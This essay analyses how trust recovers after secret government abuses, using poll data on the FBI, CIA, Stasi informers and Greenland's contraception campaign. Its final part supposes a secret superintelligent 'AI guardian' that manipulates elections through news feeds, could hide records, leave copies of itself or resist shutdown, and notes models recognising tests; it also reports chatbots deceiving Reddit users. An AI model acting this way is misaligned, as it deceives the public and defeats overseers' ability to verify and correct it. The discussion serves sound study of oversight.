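Rules can raise trust only among people who know about them, and four decades after the scandals most Americans had not noticed one of the main reforms, oversight by Congress. An early University of Texas poll on the intelligence agencies, described by Lawfare, asked respondents to choose from a list the institution mainly responsible for monitoring the agencies. Only 20 per cent chose Congress, while 21 per cent chose the federal courts and 24 per cent chose the National Security Council, a body of the president's own advisers.

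People seem more willing to support surveillance when they are told there is a check on it. In July 2013, a month after Snowden's first leaks, the Pew Research Center described a surveillance program to about 2,000 people and told half of them that it had court approval. Support was 12 points higher in that half. This is good experimental evidence about support for a program, but it doesn't measure trust in the agency running it. Someone might support a wiretap only with a judge's approval because she doesn't trust the NSA to act alone.

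Confidence in the people running the intelligence agencies remains limited. In a 2023 poll, 18 per cent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in them, 49 per cent had some and 31 per cent had hardly any, according to AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed*. Six years of Texas polls found that most people consider the agencies vital and effective, but the Intelligence Studies Project's *2023-2024 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* concludes that the agencies' efforts to be more open have not overcome widespread concern about privacy and civil liberties. Americans trust the agencies' competence more than their restraint, which was the subject of the laws of the 1970s. The polls cannot show what confidence would have been without those laws.

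### Reform as support for an apology

The philosopher Pablo de Greiff, later the first UN special rapporteur on truth, justice, reparation and guarantees of non-recurrence, argues that trusting an institution means more than being able to predict what it will do. A driver who knows that a corrupt policeman will ask for a bribe can predict his behavior but does not trust him. To trust an institution, people must also believe that its officials share certain norms and regard them as binding. An apology affirms those norms in public, but officials can apologize without meaning it. Reform gives people reason to believe they mean it, and the apology explains what the reform is for.

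The experiment on Clinton's apology gives some support to the claim that affirming norms isn't enough. The apology impressed readers but didn't significantly raise their trust in the government.

The assumption that rules reveal what officials believe is harder to defend. In Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment, some people credited the contract rather than their partner. A patient may similarly conclude that researchers ask for consent only because they would otherwise lose their funding. She can then rely on them, which may be all she needs, but by de Greiff's own definition she does not yet trust them. Rules that officials adopt voluntarily, or keep when they could drop them, are better evidence of what they believe. By that measure, Congress's 2008 decision to legalise what the NSA had been doing gave people reason to doubt that officials believed in the rules the agency had broken.

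His argument also assumes that people connect the reform with the apology. Clinton spoke 23 years after the National Research Act, and many listeners had probably never heard of it. An experiment could give everyone the same apology and tell only half of them about the review boards. David's data could already provide a rough version of this test, since some respondents heard that Novak both confessed and lost his job. If dismissal made confession more persuasive, the two together should have raised trust by more than the sum of their separate effects. David's published results include only the separate effects.

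Apologies may also lead to new rules. *More Than Words*, a report on apologies as a form of reparation, accepts that an apology cannot fully restore trust on its own but argues that it can help people pressing for reform. The bioethics commission that Clinton extended as part of his apology later recommended that federal protections cover all research on people, whoever funded it. Congress never passed such a law, so privately funded studies that don't involve drugs or devices can still fall outside the rules written because of Tuskegee.

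## How long recovery took

When President Clinton apologised for the Tuskegee study, 25 years after its exposure, most of the men were dead. Recovery can be slow because the program stayed secret for a long time, because the government took years to respond after the exposure, or because the response took years to change people's minds. The table lists these intervals separately, and its last column is blank where there is no measurement to report.

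| Case | Wrong to exposure | Exposure to response | Response to measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study | 1932 to 1972 (40 years) | Settlement 1974 (2 years), apology 1997 (25 years) | |
| Altered evidence on internment | 1943 to 1982 (39 years) | Apology and payments law 1988 (6 years) | |
| Plutonium injections | 1945 to 1993 (48 years) | Apology 1995 (2 years), payments agreed 1996 (3 years) | |
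| FBI and CIA spying on Americans | 1950s to 1974 (about 20 years) | Senate inquiry 1975 (1 month), surveillance law 1978 (4 years) | FBI rating still lower in 2001 |
| Stasi informers | 1950 to 1989 (39 years) | Law opening the files 1991 (2 years) | Trust still lower where informers were denser |
| Greenland contraception campaign | 1966 to 2022 (56 years) | Apology 2025 (3 years), payments law 2026 (4 years) | |

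South Africa has no row because its truth commission was exposure and response at once.

In every row, the program stayed secret for longer than the government took to act once it was exposed. Long secrecy also limits whose trust can recover. A man who was 25 when the Tuskegee study began would have been 90 when Clinton apologized for it, so any later rise in trust would mostly have been among other people.

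### The FBI's lost popularity

Public opinion of the FBI is the best documented, because Gallup asked about it before the scandals. Interviewers asked people to rate the FBI from plus 5 (liked very much) to minus 5 (disliked very much), and Gallup counted plus 4 and plus 5 as very favourable. *Americans Still Have Moderately Favorable Opinion of FBI* (Carlson, 2001) gives the results as percentages.

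| Gallup poll | Very favourable | Favourable | Unfavourable or very unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1965 | 84 | 12 | under 1 |
| July 1973 | 52 | 33 | 11 |
| October–November 1975 | 37 | 43 | 16 |
| July 2001 | 27 | 44 | 24 |

Swift's *In 1975, an FBI Under Fire* attributes the fall to the Senate's revelations, but the dates don't fit. The FBI had already lost 32 of the 47 points by July 1973, a year and a half before the Senate created the Church Committee. The committee opened its public hearings on the bureau on 18 November 1975, two weeks after Gallup finished interviewing. Earlier news probably did some of the damage. Burglars sent stolen FBI files to newspapers in 1971, and the bureau's acting director resigned in April 1973 after destroying papers connected with Watergate.

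Americans were also losing faith in the whole government. Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Government* (2024) tracks how many people trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The share was 77 per cent in 1964, 65 in 1966, 53 in late 1972 and 36 in late 1974, and it was still 36 in February 1976. A reasonable guess for 1965 is 71, the midpoint between the surveys on either side. Subtracting the general fall from the FBI's gives

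(37 − 84) − (36 − 71) = −12

This suggests that the FBI lost 12 points more than the government as a whole. But if everyone with a favourable opinion counts, and not just the enthusiasts, the FBI fell only from 96 to 80, and the answer changes sign:

(80 − 96) − (36 − 71) = +19

The two series use different questions, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether exposure hurt the FBI in particular. Enthusiasm for the bureau fell sharply, but few people became hostile to it.

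The polls show no sign of recovery by 2001, when the very favourable share was ten points lower than in 1975. General trust hardly changed over most of that period and stood at 34 per cent in 1998, so the national mood does not explain the difference. But the 2001 poll is a poor test, because Gallup asked the question by telephone without the card, and the FBI had just admitted mishandling files in the trial of Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber.

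A full return to 84 per cent would have been a strange goal, because the people who admired the FBI in the 1965 poll did not know that it had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter a year earlier.

### The CIA after 1974

The CIA was less popular to begin with. The pollster Louis Harris asked whether it was doing an excellent, pretty good, only fair or poor job, and counted the last two answers as negative. Between December 1974, when Seymour Hersh's story appeared, and December 1975, positive ratings barely changed, from 31 to 32 per cent. Negative ratings rose from 39 to 49 per cent, and the share who were unsure fell from 30 to 19 per cent. The exposure seems to have given many people their first opinion of the agency rather than turning its supporters against it.

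*Poll Data Regarding the C.I.A* (Plessey, 1976), a memo to the agency's incoming director, George Bush, noted the same shift. Plessey also complained that many of Harris's questions pushed people toward negative answers. But one Harris question encouraged a positive answer, asking whether the CIA and FBI had "learned their lessons" and would now run things properly. Only 30 per cent agreed, and 41 per cent disagreed. The Church Committee did not gain the trust that the agencies had lost, since 38 per cent rated its work positively and 40 per cent negatively.

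By the 1980s, most Americans again had a favourable opinion of the CIA. Pew Research Center (2018) lists favourable ratings from the Roper Organization of 58 per cent in 1984, 53 in 1985, 61 in 1986 and 52 in 1987. These figures show that the scandals had not left the public permanently hostile, but they don't measure how far opinion had recovered since 1975, because Roper's question differed from Harris's.

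The 1987 drop followed the exposure of the secret arms sales to Iran, but with one poll a year, it is hard to tell a scandal's effect from ordinary variation. The rating had risen by almost as much the year before, without any comparable reform. The CIA's rating in Pew's own polls was 49 per cent in 1999 and 62 per cent in 2017.

### Party loyalty and the national mood

Opinions of the FBI have since followed party politics. In 2003, under a Republican president, 63 per cent of Republicans and 44 per cent of Democrats told Gallup that the FBI was doing an excellent or good job, according to an opinion article in CT Mirror (2023). But for most of the decade before 2018, about seven in ten people in both parties had a favourable view of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans have soured on the FBI, reflecting Trump’s attacks, poll shows* (2018).

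President Trump's attacks on the bureau ended that agreement. Pew Research Center's *Majorities Express Favorable Opinions of Several Federal Agencies, Including the FBI* (2018) found that favourable views among Republicans had fallen from 65 to 55 per cent in a year, while 78 per cent of Democrats viewed the bureau favourably. Having a Republican president was evidently not enough to make Republicans trust the FBI while he was attacking it.

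Republicans' and Democrats' views of the FBI reversed after Trump returned to office in 2025 and chose his own director for the bureau. The Republican figure rose from 38 per cent in 2023 to 54 per cent in 2025, according to JNS's *Improving GOP views of US agencies maybe tied to Trump admin*, while Pew Research Center found that Democrats' views had worsened since 2024. If the tighter rules on FBI searches that Congress passed in 2024 had restored trust, Democrats' views should not have worsened. The Republican recovery took about two years and probably owed more to who was running the bureau than to any effort to repair trust.

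Ratings also rise and fall across the whole government. Gallup (2022) recorded double-digit declines at eight agencies and departments between 2019 and 2021, including the Postal Service. Positive job ratings fell from 60 to 41 per cent for the CIA and from 57 to 44 per cent for the FBI. A year later they had risen to 52 and 50 per cent, so an apology from either agency in the autumn of 2021 would have appeared to improve its ratings.

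The latest figures are low for both agencies:

- In autumn 2026, 48 per cent of Americans viewed the FBI favourably and 36 per cent unfavourably, according to Atske (2026), in *How Americans View Federal Agencies*. That placed it level with the Federal Reserve and behind only three of the twelve agencies in the survey.
- The CIA's job rating fell by 10 points to a record low in September 2025, according to Gallup (2025). In June 2026, 46 per cent of likely voters viewed it favourably and 41 per cent unfavourably, according to Rasmussen Reports' *46% View CIA Favorably*.
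- YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) asked about trust directly in February. Distrust outweighed trust by 2 points for the FBI and 10 for the CIA.

The FBI's 48 per cent is well below the 66 per cent that Pew found in 2018, though Pew's switch since then from telephone interviews to an online panel may account for some of the difference. General trust in government also fell, from 22 per cent to 17 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025). *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports new lows in job ratings for the Defense, State and Justice Departments.

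Party loyalty and the national mood explain most of the large changes in these series, and none of those changes can be clearly traced to the reforms of the 1970s.

### Stasi informers and lasting distrust

Lichter and colleagues' comparison of East German counties provides better evidence that distrust can last. The Stasi ran its county offices through district headquarters, and some headquarters recruited informers more heavily than others. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore have very different numbers of informers, though their people lived much the same lives.

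Comparing neighbours does not remove every problem, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in a county whose people already distrusted the state. The study's instrumental variable is meant to solve this by counting only differences that came from how the Stasi was organised. An invented example shows the principle. Suppose that district policy alone gave one county 5 informers per 1,000 people and its neighbour 3, and that years later 40 per cent of people in the first county trusted the courts, against 44 per cent in the second. The effect of each extra informer per 1,000 people would be

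(40 − 44) / (5 − 3) = −2 percentage points

In an earlier version of their study, Lichter and colleagues reported lower trust, lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment where spying had been denser.

The method assumes that district borders affected later trust only through spying. But the Communist Party also organised its local leadership by district, so a harsh party boss could have damaged trust on one side of a border in other ways. Trust could also have fallen in the heavily spied-on counties because trusting people were more likely to leave after 1990, even if nobody who stayed became less trusting.

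The comparison also does not separate the harm of being spied on from the harm of finding out. Counties with more informers presumably also had more people who later learned from their files that a friend had informed on them. Researchers could separate the two harms by comparing trust before and after people read their files, in counties with similar numbers of informers.

### A faster response in Greenland

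Between 1966 and 1991, while Denmark controlled Greenland's health service, doctors fitted thousands of women and girls, some as young as 12, with contraceptive coils, often without their knowledge. *Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland* (Baker, 2026) reports that a joint Danish and Greenlandic inquiry put the number at about 4,000 and found that Danish officials had wanted to reduce the birth rate. *Offer för spiralskandalen får 300 000* (Eriksson, 2026) gives a figure of at least 4,500.

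A Danish podcast brought the contraception campaign to wide attention in 2022. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen apologised in August 2025, shortly before the inquiry published its report. Parliament approved compensation by a large majority on 27 August 2026, according to All Things Nordic's *Denmark Approved Compensation for Greenlandic Women Subjected to Contraception Without Consent* (2026). Each woman can claim 300,000 kroner, or about 64,000 Canadian dollars.

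Denmark completed its inquiry, apology and payment in just over four years, much faster than the United States did after Tuskegee, but still too slowly for some victims. Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, asked how many people had died between the apology and the compensation. A girl who was 12 in 1966 was about 72 by the time of the vote.

Other reactions suggest the matter is unresolved. An AFP photograph in Yeni Özgür Politika's *Grönlandlı kadınlara tazminat ödenecek* shows an Inuit woman standing with her back to Frederiksen at a meeting in Nuuk, Greenland's capital. Eriksson reports that Greenland's government has made new demands of Denmark. The responses of one woman and of politicians cannot show how most of the victims feel.

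The compensation law is only three months old, so it is too early to know whether the payments will change Greenlanders' trust in Denmark. Even if trust rises, it would be hard to attribute the rise to the payments, because President Trump's campaign to acquire Greenland may also have changed how Greenlanders see Denmark. A useful survey would compare women who received coils without their consent with other Greenlandic women of the same age, before and after the payments. Both groups have lived through the same dispute with the United States, so a larger rise among the women who were paid would be some evidence that the payments helped repair trust.

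Clinic records could help show whether trust is recovering. Naaja Nathanielsen, Greenland's other member of the Danish parliament, told Baker that many women now seek abortions when they might otherwise have used contraception, and blamed the trauma of the campaign. She gave no figures, but if she is right, more women should eventually choose contraception when a doctor offers it as trust recovers.

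### Competing explanations for slow recovery

Høegh-Dam's complaint supports the view that governments respond too late. The best test would vary the date of the response among people who suffered the same wrong. If Denmark could not process all the claims at once, it could do this fairly by paying them in random order and surveying the women while some were still waiting. If the delay itself does damage, women who waited longer should trust the state less even after they have been paid.

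A quick response does not guarantee that trust will recover. The Senate began investigating the CIA about a month after Hersh's story, but negative ratings of the agency rose that year, probably in part because the inquiry revealed more abuses.

Continuing ill-treatment may also explain why distrust lasted. The German counties that the Stasi spied on heavily also had more unemployment, and people who lost their jobs may distrust today's officials for reasons that have little to do with the Stasi. Comparing only people with the same employment record would not solve this, because the spying may have helped cause the unemployment, and the comparison would then leave out part of the spying's effect.

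Researchers could get a cleaner test of whether distrust depends on local conditions by following East Germans from heavily and lightly spied-on counties who settled in the same western city, where they dealt with the same employers and officials. If the gap in trust between the two groups closed, conditions back home had probably been sustaining it, but if it persisted, people had brought their distrust with them. Because both groups moved, the comparison would not simply reflect any difference in trust between people who move and those who stay.

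Distrust can also outlive the people who had the original experience, if parents pass it on. The surveys of Japanese Americans are consistent with this, since even the fourth generation lacked trust in the government, but later discrimination could have had the same effect. Greenland allows a clearer comparison between the daughters of women whom doctors fitted with coils and the daughters of women of the same age who did not get one. Both groups now use the same clinics, so if the first is more reluctant to see a doctor, the cause is more likely to be what their mothers told them, or did not tell them, than how the clinics treat them today.

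Family memory is a weaker explanation among the general public. Republicans' opinion of the FBI rose by 16 points in two years, so most people's views of an agency can evidently change in less than a generation. Memory is more likely to matter in families and places that the secret program directly harmed.

The replacement of generations can produce a recovery without repairing anyone's trust. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who remember a scandal trust the agency, as do 50 per cent of those too young to remember it. If people who remember it make up 80 per cent of adults, overall trust is

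0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34 per cent

Thirty years later, when they make up only 30 per cent, it is

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 44 per cent

Trust can rise by 10 points without anyone changing their mind, if more trusting young people replace older ones. Pollsters can check for this by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next. If trust rises within each group, and not only in the national average, people are changing their minds.

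Younger people sometimes view an agency less favorably than older people do. Lawfare's *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence in 2020* found that younger Americans were less likely than older Americans to consider the intelligence agencies necessary, although few of them could remember the Church Committee. They may come to value the agencies more as they age. If they don't, support for the agencies will fall as the generation that lived through the scandals dies.

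## What an AI guardian could do after being discovered

Human governments ran the Tuskegee syphilis study, the CIA's mail-opening program and the Stasi's informer network. Their officials retired, lost elections or died, and they usually left files that someone else could open. An AI guardian is a hypothetical superintelligent system (one far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task) that secretly steers human affairs toward what it judges to be good for humanity. Unlike those officials, it would not grow old, and it might be able to rewrite its own files.

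### A pandemic prevented and elections steered

Suppose a guardian has operated in secret for ten years. In the third year it found a small group engineering a virus that could have killed tens of millions of people, and it corrupted the group's DNA orders so that the virus never worked. It also concluded that the world needed governments that would spend more on disease control, so in eleven national elections it changed which news stories undecided voters saw online, though it never altered a ballot. In the tenth year a statistician notices that rival news sites had shifted their coverage in the same way in the same marginal districts, and newspapers publish her findings. The guardian admits that she is right and adds that it once prevented a pandemic.

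In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", machines that manage the world economy make small, deliberate errors that cause their opponents to lose their positions. A politician is horrified when he learns of this, but a psychologist who studies robots thinks it may be wonderful. The story ends before anyone has to decide what to do about the machines.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a "protector god", an AI that looks after people but hides so well that many doubt it exists. In a story he published in Nautilus, a group called the Omegas secretly uses an AI called Prometheus to make money, and later for political influence. Prometheus does online piecework for Amazon so well that nobody suspects a machine, and it earns more than $2 for every dollar the Omegas spend on computing. Courts could try people like the Omegas if they had been giving the guardian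 orders, but in the election example nobody gave orders, so the offender is the system itself.

### Full disclosure

The guardian could start by publishing everything it has done. Historians learned the truth about the American programs partly because officials failed to destroy every copy of the evidence. One copy of General DeWitt's original report survived, and MKULTRA papers were found in a second archive. A guardian that manages its own records might leave no stray copies, so people would have little to check its account against.

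A confession is also more convincing when the offender was unlikely to be caught. The guardian can no longer make that kind of confession about the elections, and announcing that it prevented a pandemic is closer to boasting. It could still reveal something damaging that nobody suspected, such as having ruined the career of an honest scientist who was close to finding it. But people couldn't tell whether it had confessed to everything or had revealed a small secret to protect a larger one. During Watergate, President Nixon and his aides discussed a similar tactic, which they called a "modified limited hang out".

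The virus makes full disclosure even harder. Publishing everything would show other people how to make it, so even an honest guardian would withhold some details, and readers would have to take its word that safety was the reason. They would have grounds for doubt, because the Atomic Energy Commission's 1947 memo shows that officials used secrecy to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes the nearest real case. University of Zurich researchers used dozens of chatbots to post more than a thousand comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second AI model guessed each target's age, gender, ethnicity,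 location and politics from their old posts so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

In March 2025 the researchers told the forum's moderators what they had done, as a disclosure step in their approved study plan. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the moderators' account of what followed. The researchers gave the moderators a list of accounts and a draft of their results. They apologised to the moderators for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators understandably still asked for an apology, since the researchers had not apologised to the users for deceiving them.

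The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks. But the university considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and would not advise against publication. The moderators told users about the experiment in April. Within days, Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called it "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. The university then said it was investigating and would keep the results unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

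Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this changed users' trust. The researchers' coming forward did not settle the matter, and the moderators were helped by two outside conditions that an AI guardian might not face. Reddit, not the university, held the comments, so the moderators could check the researchers' story and leave the surviving comments up for users to read. Reddit could also threaten to sue the university. The ethics commission was in a weaker position, since the researchers had switched from the arguments it approved to personalised ones without consulting it.

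### An apology from a machine

Clinton apologised for a study he had no part in, so listeners had some reason to expect better from the people now in charge. The guardian would be apologising for its own acts, and it would still have the abilities it had when it committed them and quite possibly the same aims.

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested a small version of the guardian's offence, a lie told for someone's own good. People in a driving simulation rushed a friend to hospital, and a robot assistant slowed them down by falsely warning of police ahead. Afterwards they learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several replies. *What happens when robots lie?* reports that no apology fully restored trust, and that the most effective was a simple "I'm sorry" that did not admit to lying. The researchers found this worrying because it suggests that people mistake a machine's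 lies for malfunctions. A guardian couldn't benefit from that mistake once newspapers had reported its election campaigns. When the robot admitted lying, explaining why worked best.

Denying responsibility would probably be worse than apologising. In Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), a robot broke a promise to 82 people during a competitive game, then either apologised or denied responsibility. Its wording presented the breach as a failure of either skill or integrity. Players were more likely to retaliate when the robot denied a breach of integrity. This fits the experiments on job applicants, in which denial protected a cheat only while the charge was unproven, because the players had seen the robot break its promise.

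An official apology expresses remorse, and many people doubt that a machine can feel any. *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) found that apologies worked better on people who thought the robot had conscious experience. Believing that it could act intentionally made no difference. A guardian that people regard as brilliant but unfeeling would get little from an apology. If it convinced them that it was suffering, they might suspect more manipulation.

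Newer studies suggest that explanations and visible corrections matter more than expressions of regret, at least to some people:

- *Who’s Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare apologies from chatbots. They generally preferred ones that explained the error. After a biased answer, however, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the emotional effect, and after a fabricated one they had no clear preference.
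- *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust as a robot helped with construction-style tasks, failed and apologised. Pessimistic participants cared most about seeing it correct the error, while optimists mostly shrugged off a single failure. People aged 18 to 24 soon lost the trust that the apology had restored.

A secret guardian would also find it harder to repair trust because it can explain itself only after the breach. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it tried to repair their trust after a breach than if it tried during one.

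Most of these experiments concern errors by fairly simple machines, and even then trust was not fully repaired. In a study of 240 people described by the World Economic Forum (2023), a robot co-worker made three mistakes, and no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its trustworthiness. Participants in such studies at least know that the robot cannot outwit them. An apology from a system that has spent ten years learning what moves voters would be harder to judge, because a sincere guardian and an insincere one would both word it perfectly.

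### An inquiry led by people

The Church Committee was credible partly because it was independent of President Ford. People could appoint their own investigators to examine the guardian, and it might cooperate fully. But the investigators would read its records on computers, discuss them by email and probably need other AI systems to search them, since ten years of its activity would fill far more than the 110,000 documents the senators reviewed. The guardian could interfere with any of these steps.

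People might also believe an inquiry only if it blamed the guardian, since readers in Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment gave a judge little extra credibility when he cleared the government. If an inquiry cleared the guardian, people would also worry that the guardian had steered the investigators as it had steered the voters.

AI companies have begun to admit outside investigators, on terms the companies help set. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company gave employee-like access in October 2026 to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. OpenAI admitted four groups in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds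 Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the access was too narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

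METR and Apollo Research can both tell readers that redactions have affected what they can show. This safeguard works only for evidence the assessors have seen or know to exist. A guardian could delete a record before the inquiry began, leaving nothing to redact. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions that outside investigators should answer after an AI agent acts against human intentions, and the access they might need. Investigators of a guardian would need physical access so that they could seize the machines before questioning it.

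### Compensation and costly signals

The guardian could pay its victims, though they would be hard to identify. It deceived every voter who saw the altered news, and some candidates lost elections they might have won. Nobody can calculate how much each person lost, so a flat sum, like the $20,000 that Congress promised former internees, would make more sense than individual claims.

Money would do less for the guardian's credibility, because even a large payment is not evidence of trustworthiness unless an untrustworthy guardian would find it harder to make. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers can learn about an applicant's ability from a qualification, even if the course taught nothing, provided that able people find it easier to get.

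Paying compensation would be poor evidence that a guardian had reformed, because it could do so easily. If it could earn $1 trillion a year, paying $1 billion would take 0.1 per cent of its annual income, the equivalent of $50 for someone who earns $50,000. A guardian that planned to steer the next election would pay as readily as one that had given up steering elections. The payment could still be worth making, because people can use the money.

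*From Apology to Action* (2026) describes two experiments on apologies between AI agents built on language models. In one, apologising carried no penalty. In the other, an agent that apologised could also accept a larger penalty to reduce its opponent's, but it didn't have to. The researchers made penalties matter by writing them into the rules of the game. To make a comparable sacrifice, a guardian would have to give up something that was scarce for it, most obviously power.

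### Giving up powers or accepting shutdown

Giving up power is a much better signal of reform than paying money, because a guardian that no longer meant to steer elections would lose much less by giving up the means to do so than one that still meant to.

A guardian's willingness to give up its access is an imperfect signal of sincerity, because a sincere guardian might refuse. It may have found the virus through the same access to private messages that let it influence voters, and it might expect people to die if it gave that access up. Its refusal would then come from concern for them, but it would look the same as a refusal from a guardian that wanted to stay in charge. People could ask for something narrower, such as an end to its access to news sites, while officials supervised its work on disease. But access is easier to take away than skill, and any official who talked to the guardian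 every day would still be dealing with an exceptionally persuasive system.

Shutdown is the nearest equivalent to dismissal, which raised trust in David's experiment. The ministry in his story could dismiss the informer without his permission, but people can shut down the guardian only if it lets them or they can force it to. If it lets them, that is strong evidence of good faith, provided that the shutdown is real. If they have to force it, they must control the computers it runs on and find every copy, because the guardian, unlike an official, can leave duplicates of itself elsewhere.

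If a country held a referendum and 60 per cent voted to keep the guardian, many people would suspect that it had influenced the result, since it had influenced other votes. A vote to shut it down would be easier to accept, because the guardian probably would not have steered people towards that choice. Voters might also keep the guardian because they relied on it to run their hospitals or power grid, even if they did not trust it.

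Shutting the guardian down at once would hamper the inquiry, because it is the main witness and its memory may be the only full record of what it did. Investigators would do better to disconnect it and preserve a copy that cannot run.

A replacement system could take over the guardian's useful work and apologise for the guardian, as successor governments have apologised for their predecessors. People would have reason to believe the new system only if they knew how it was made. If the guardian designed it, or chose the data that engineers trained it on, it might have the same aims and be as willing to deceive people.

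### The problem of checking

The difficulty that keeps returning is verification. It can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. People have good reason to trust a proven deceiver again only if they can check that its conduct has changed.
2. They can check this only with evidence that the deceiver does not control.
3. A system far more capable than its investigators may control all the evidence they can get.

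If these are true, people may never have good reason to trust the guardian again, even if it has changed completely.

The argument is only about whether people would have good reason to trust the guardian again. In practice, trust often returns without any checking. Republicans' opinion of the FBI recovered in two years, probably because of who was running it. The public might similarly come to like a discovered guardian because the economy was growing, or because people too young to remember the scandal had replaced those who did, but neither would show that the guardian had stopped steering elections.

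A guardian's confession is good reason to believe that it did what it admits to, even if it controls every document, because few parties invent evidence against themselves. The confession is a much weaker reason to believe that the guardian has stopped, so independent evidence is still needed for that.

The most doubtful premise is that the guardian controls all the evidence. One statistician caught it, which suggests that it could not hide everything. A suspicious person could say that the guardian let her succeed, but he could say the same about any discovery. Her success is at least somewhat more likely if the guardian makes mistakes, so it should raise people's confidence that an inquiry could find more.

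Present AI systems are not superintelligent, but they already make testing unreliable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the main limits of testing models just before release. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work by Apollo and OpenAI showing that this awareness affects how models behave. A guardian that could recognise every test could adjust its behaviour to pass, so it would not need to forge the results.

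Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people start out thinking that the guardian is as likely as not to have reformed, and that a reformed guardian would always pass an inquiry. If an unreformed one would pass 10 per cent of the time, then a pass raises their confidence that it has reformed to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.91

If an unreformed guardian could control enough of the evidence to pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises their confidence only to

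0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.51

An innocent AI guardian can do everything investigators ask and still leave them almost as unsure of its innocence as they were at the start, because they know a guilty one could have done the same. This uncertainty harms the guardian as much as it harms the public.

### Evidence the guardian could not alter

The argument would fail if people had even a few sources of evidence that were out of the guardian's reach. Some exist already, such as paper ballots in a locked warehouse, which can show that nobody changed the count. But the guardian in this example changed what voters read, so a recount would confirm the results the guardian had worked for.

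Records sealed in advance would be more useful. A standard formula can turn any file into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file changes. In 1995 the company Surety began printing hashes of its customers' documents in the *New York Times*, so that anyone could later prove a document had not changed without revealing its contents. A guardian could have published a hash of its activity log in a newspaper every day for ten years without anyone knowing what the strings meant. After the discovery it could release the logs, and people could check them against the hashes in old newspapers kept by libraries.

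A matching hash would prove only that the guardian had not changed the log since the hash was published. The log might have been false or incomplete when the guardian wrote it. The guardian could also have kept two logs, one honest and one flattering, published hashes of both, and released only the flattering one. To prevent this, people would have to require a single log in an agreed place before the system started work, and have some entries written by instruments the system did not control. Sealed records are a good precaution for the builders of powerful systems, but a guardian that nobody knew about would have had to adopt them by choice.

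People could also ask other AI systems to do the checking. Suppose three of them examine the guardian separately, and an unreformed guardian could fool each of them 20 per cent of the time. It would fool all three in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so a pass from all of them would raise people's confidence from 50 to 99 per cent. But now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the guardian has found a weakness they share. The probability that it fools all three becomes

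0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20³ = 0.306

and the same three passes raise confidence only to 77 per cent. Adding a fourth or fifth checker would hardly help, because the shared weakness accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt. Such weaknesses are likely if engineers trained the checkers on the internet during the ten years when the guardian was influencing what appeared there. Systems trained before it began would be safer in this respect, but they would be ten years out of date.

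If the guardian irreversibly gave up powers, investigators would only have to check what it could still do, not judge its intentions. South Africa set a precedent at the end of apartheid, when its government dismantled six nuclear weapons it had secretly built, then announced this in 1993. International inspectors compared the production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. They could do this because enriched uranium is hard to make and leaves physical traces. Inspectors could likewise count the guardian's chips and measure the electricity its data centres use. A hidden copy of the software would be much harder to rule out, although it would need large computers to run on, and those are difficult to hide.

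Time is a less reliable remedy. The players in Schweitzer and colleagues' money game gradually trusted a partner who kept behaving well, though those who had been deceived lagged behind. But a partner in a seven-round game has little time to wait for a better opportunity, while a guardian that expects to exist for centuries could behave perfectly for thirty years with little effect on its plans. Its record would be informative only if it had passed up chances to deceive people when it had no reason to suspect a trap.

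Waiting would help more if investigators had preserved evidence at the start. DeWitt's original report was just as damning after forty years in storage, and later investigators may have tools to read what their predecessors could not. If people disconnected a copy of the guardian in the first week, the original could no longer interfere with it, and the copy could become easier to understand each year.

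### Whether good results excuse the secrecy

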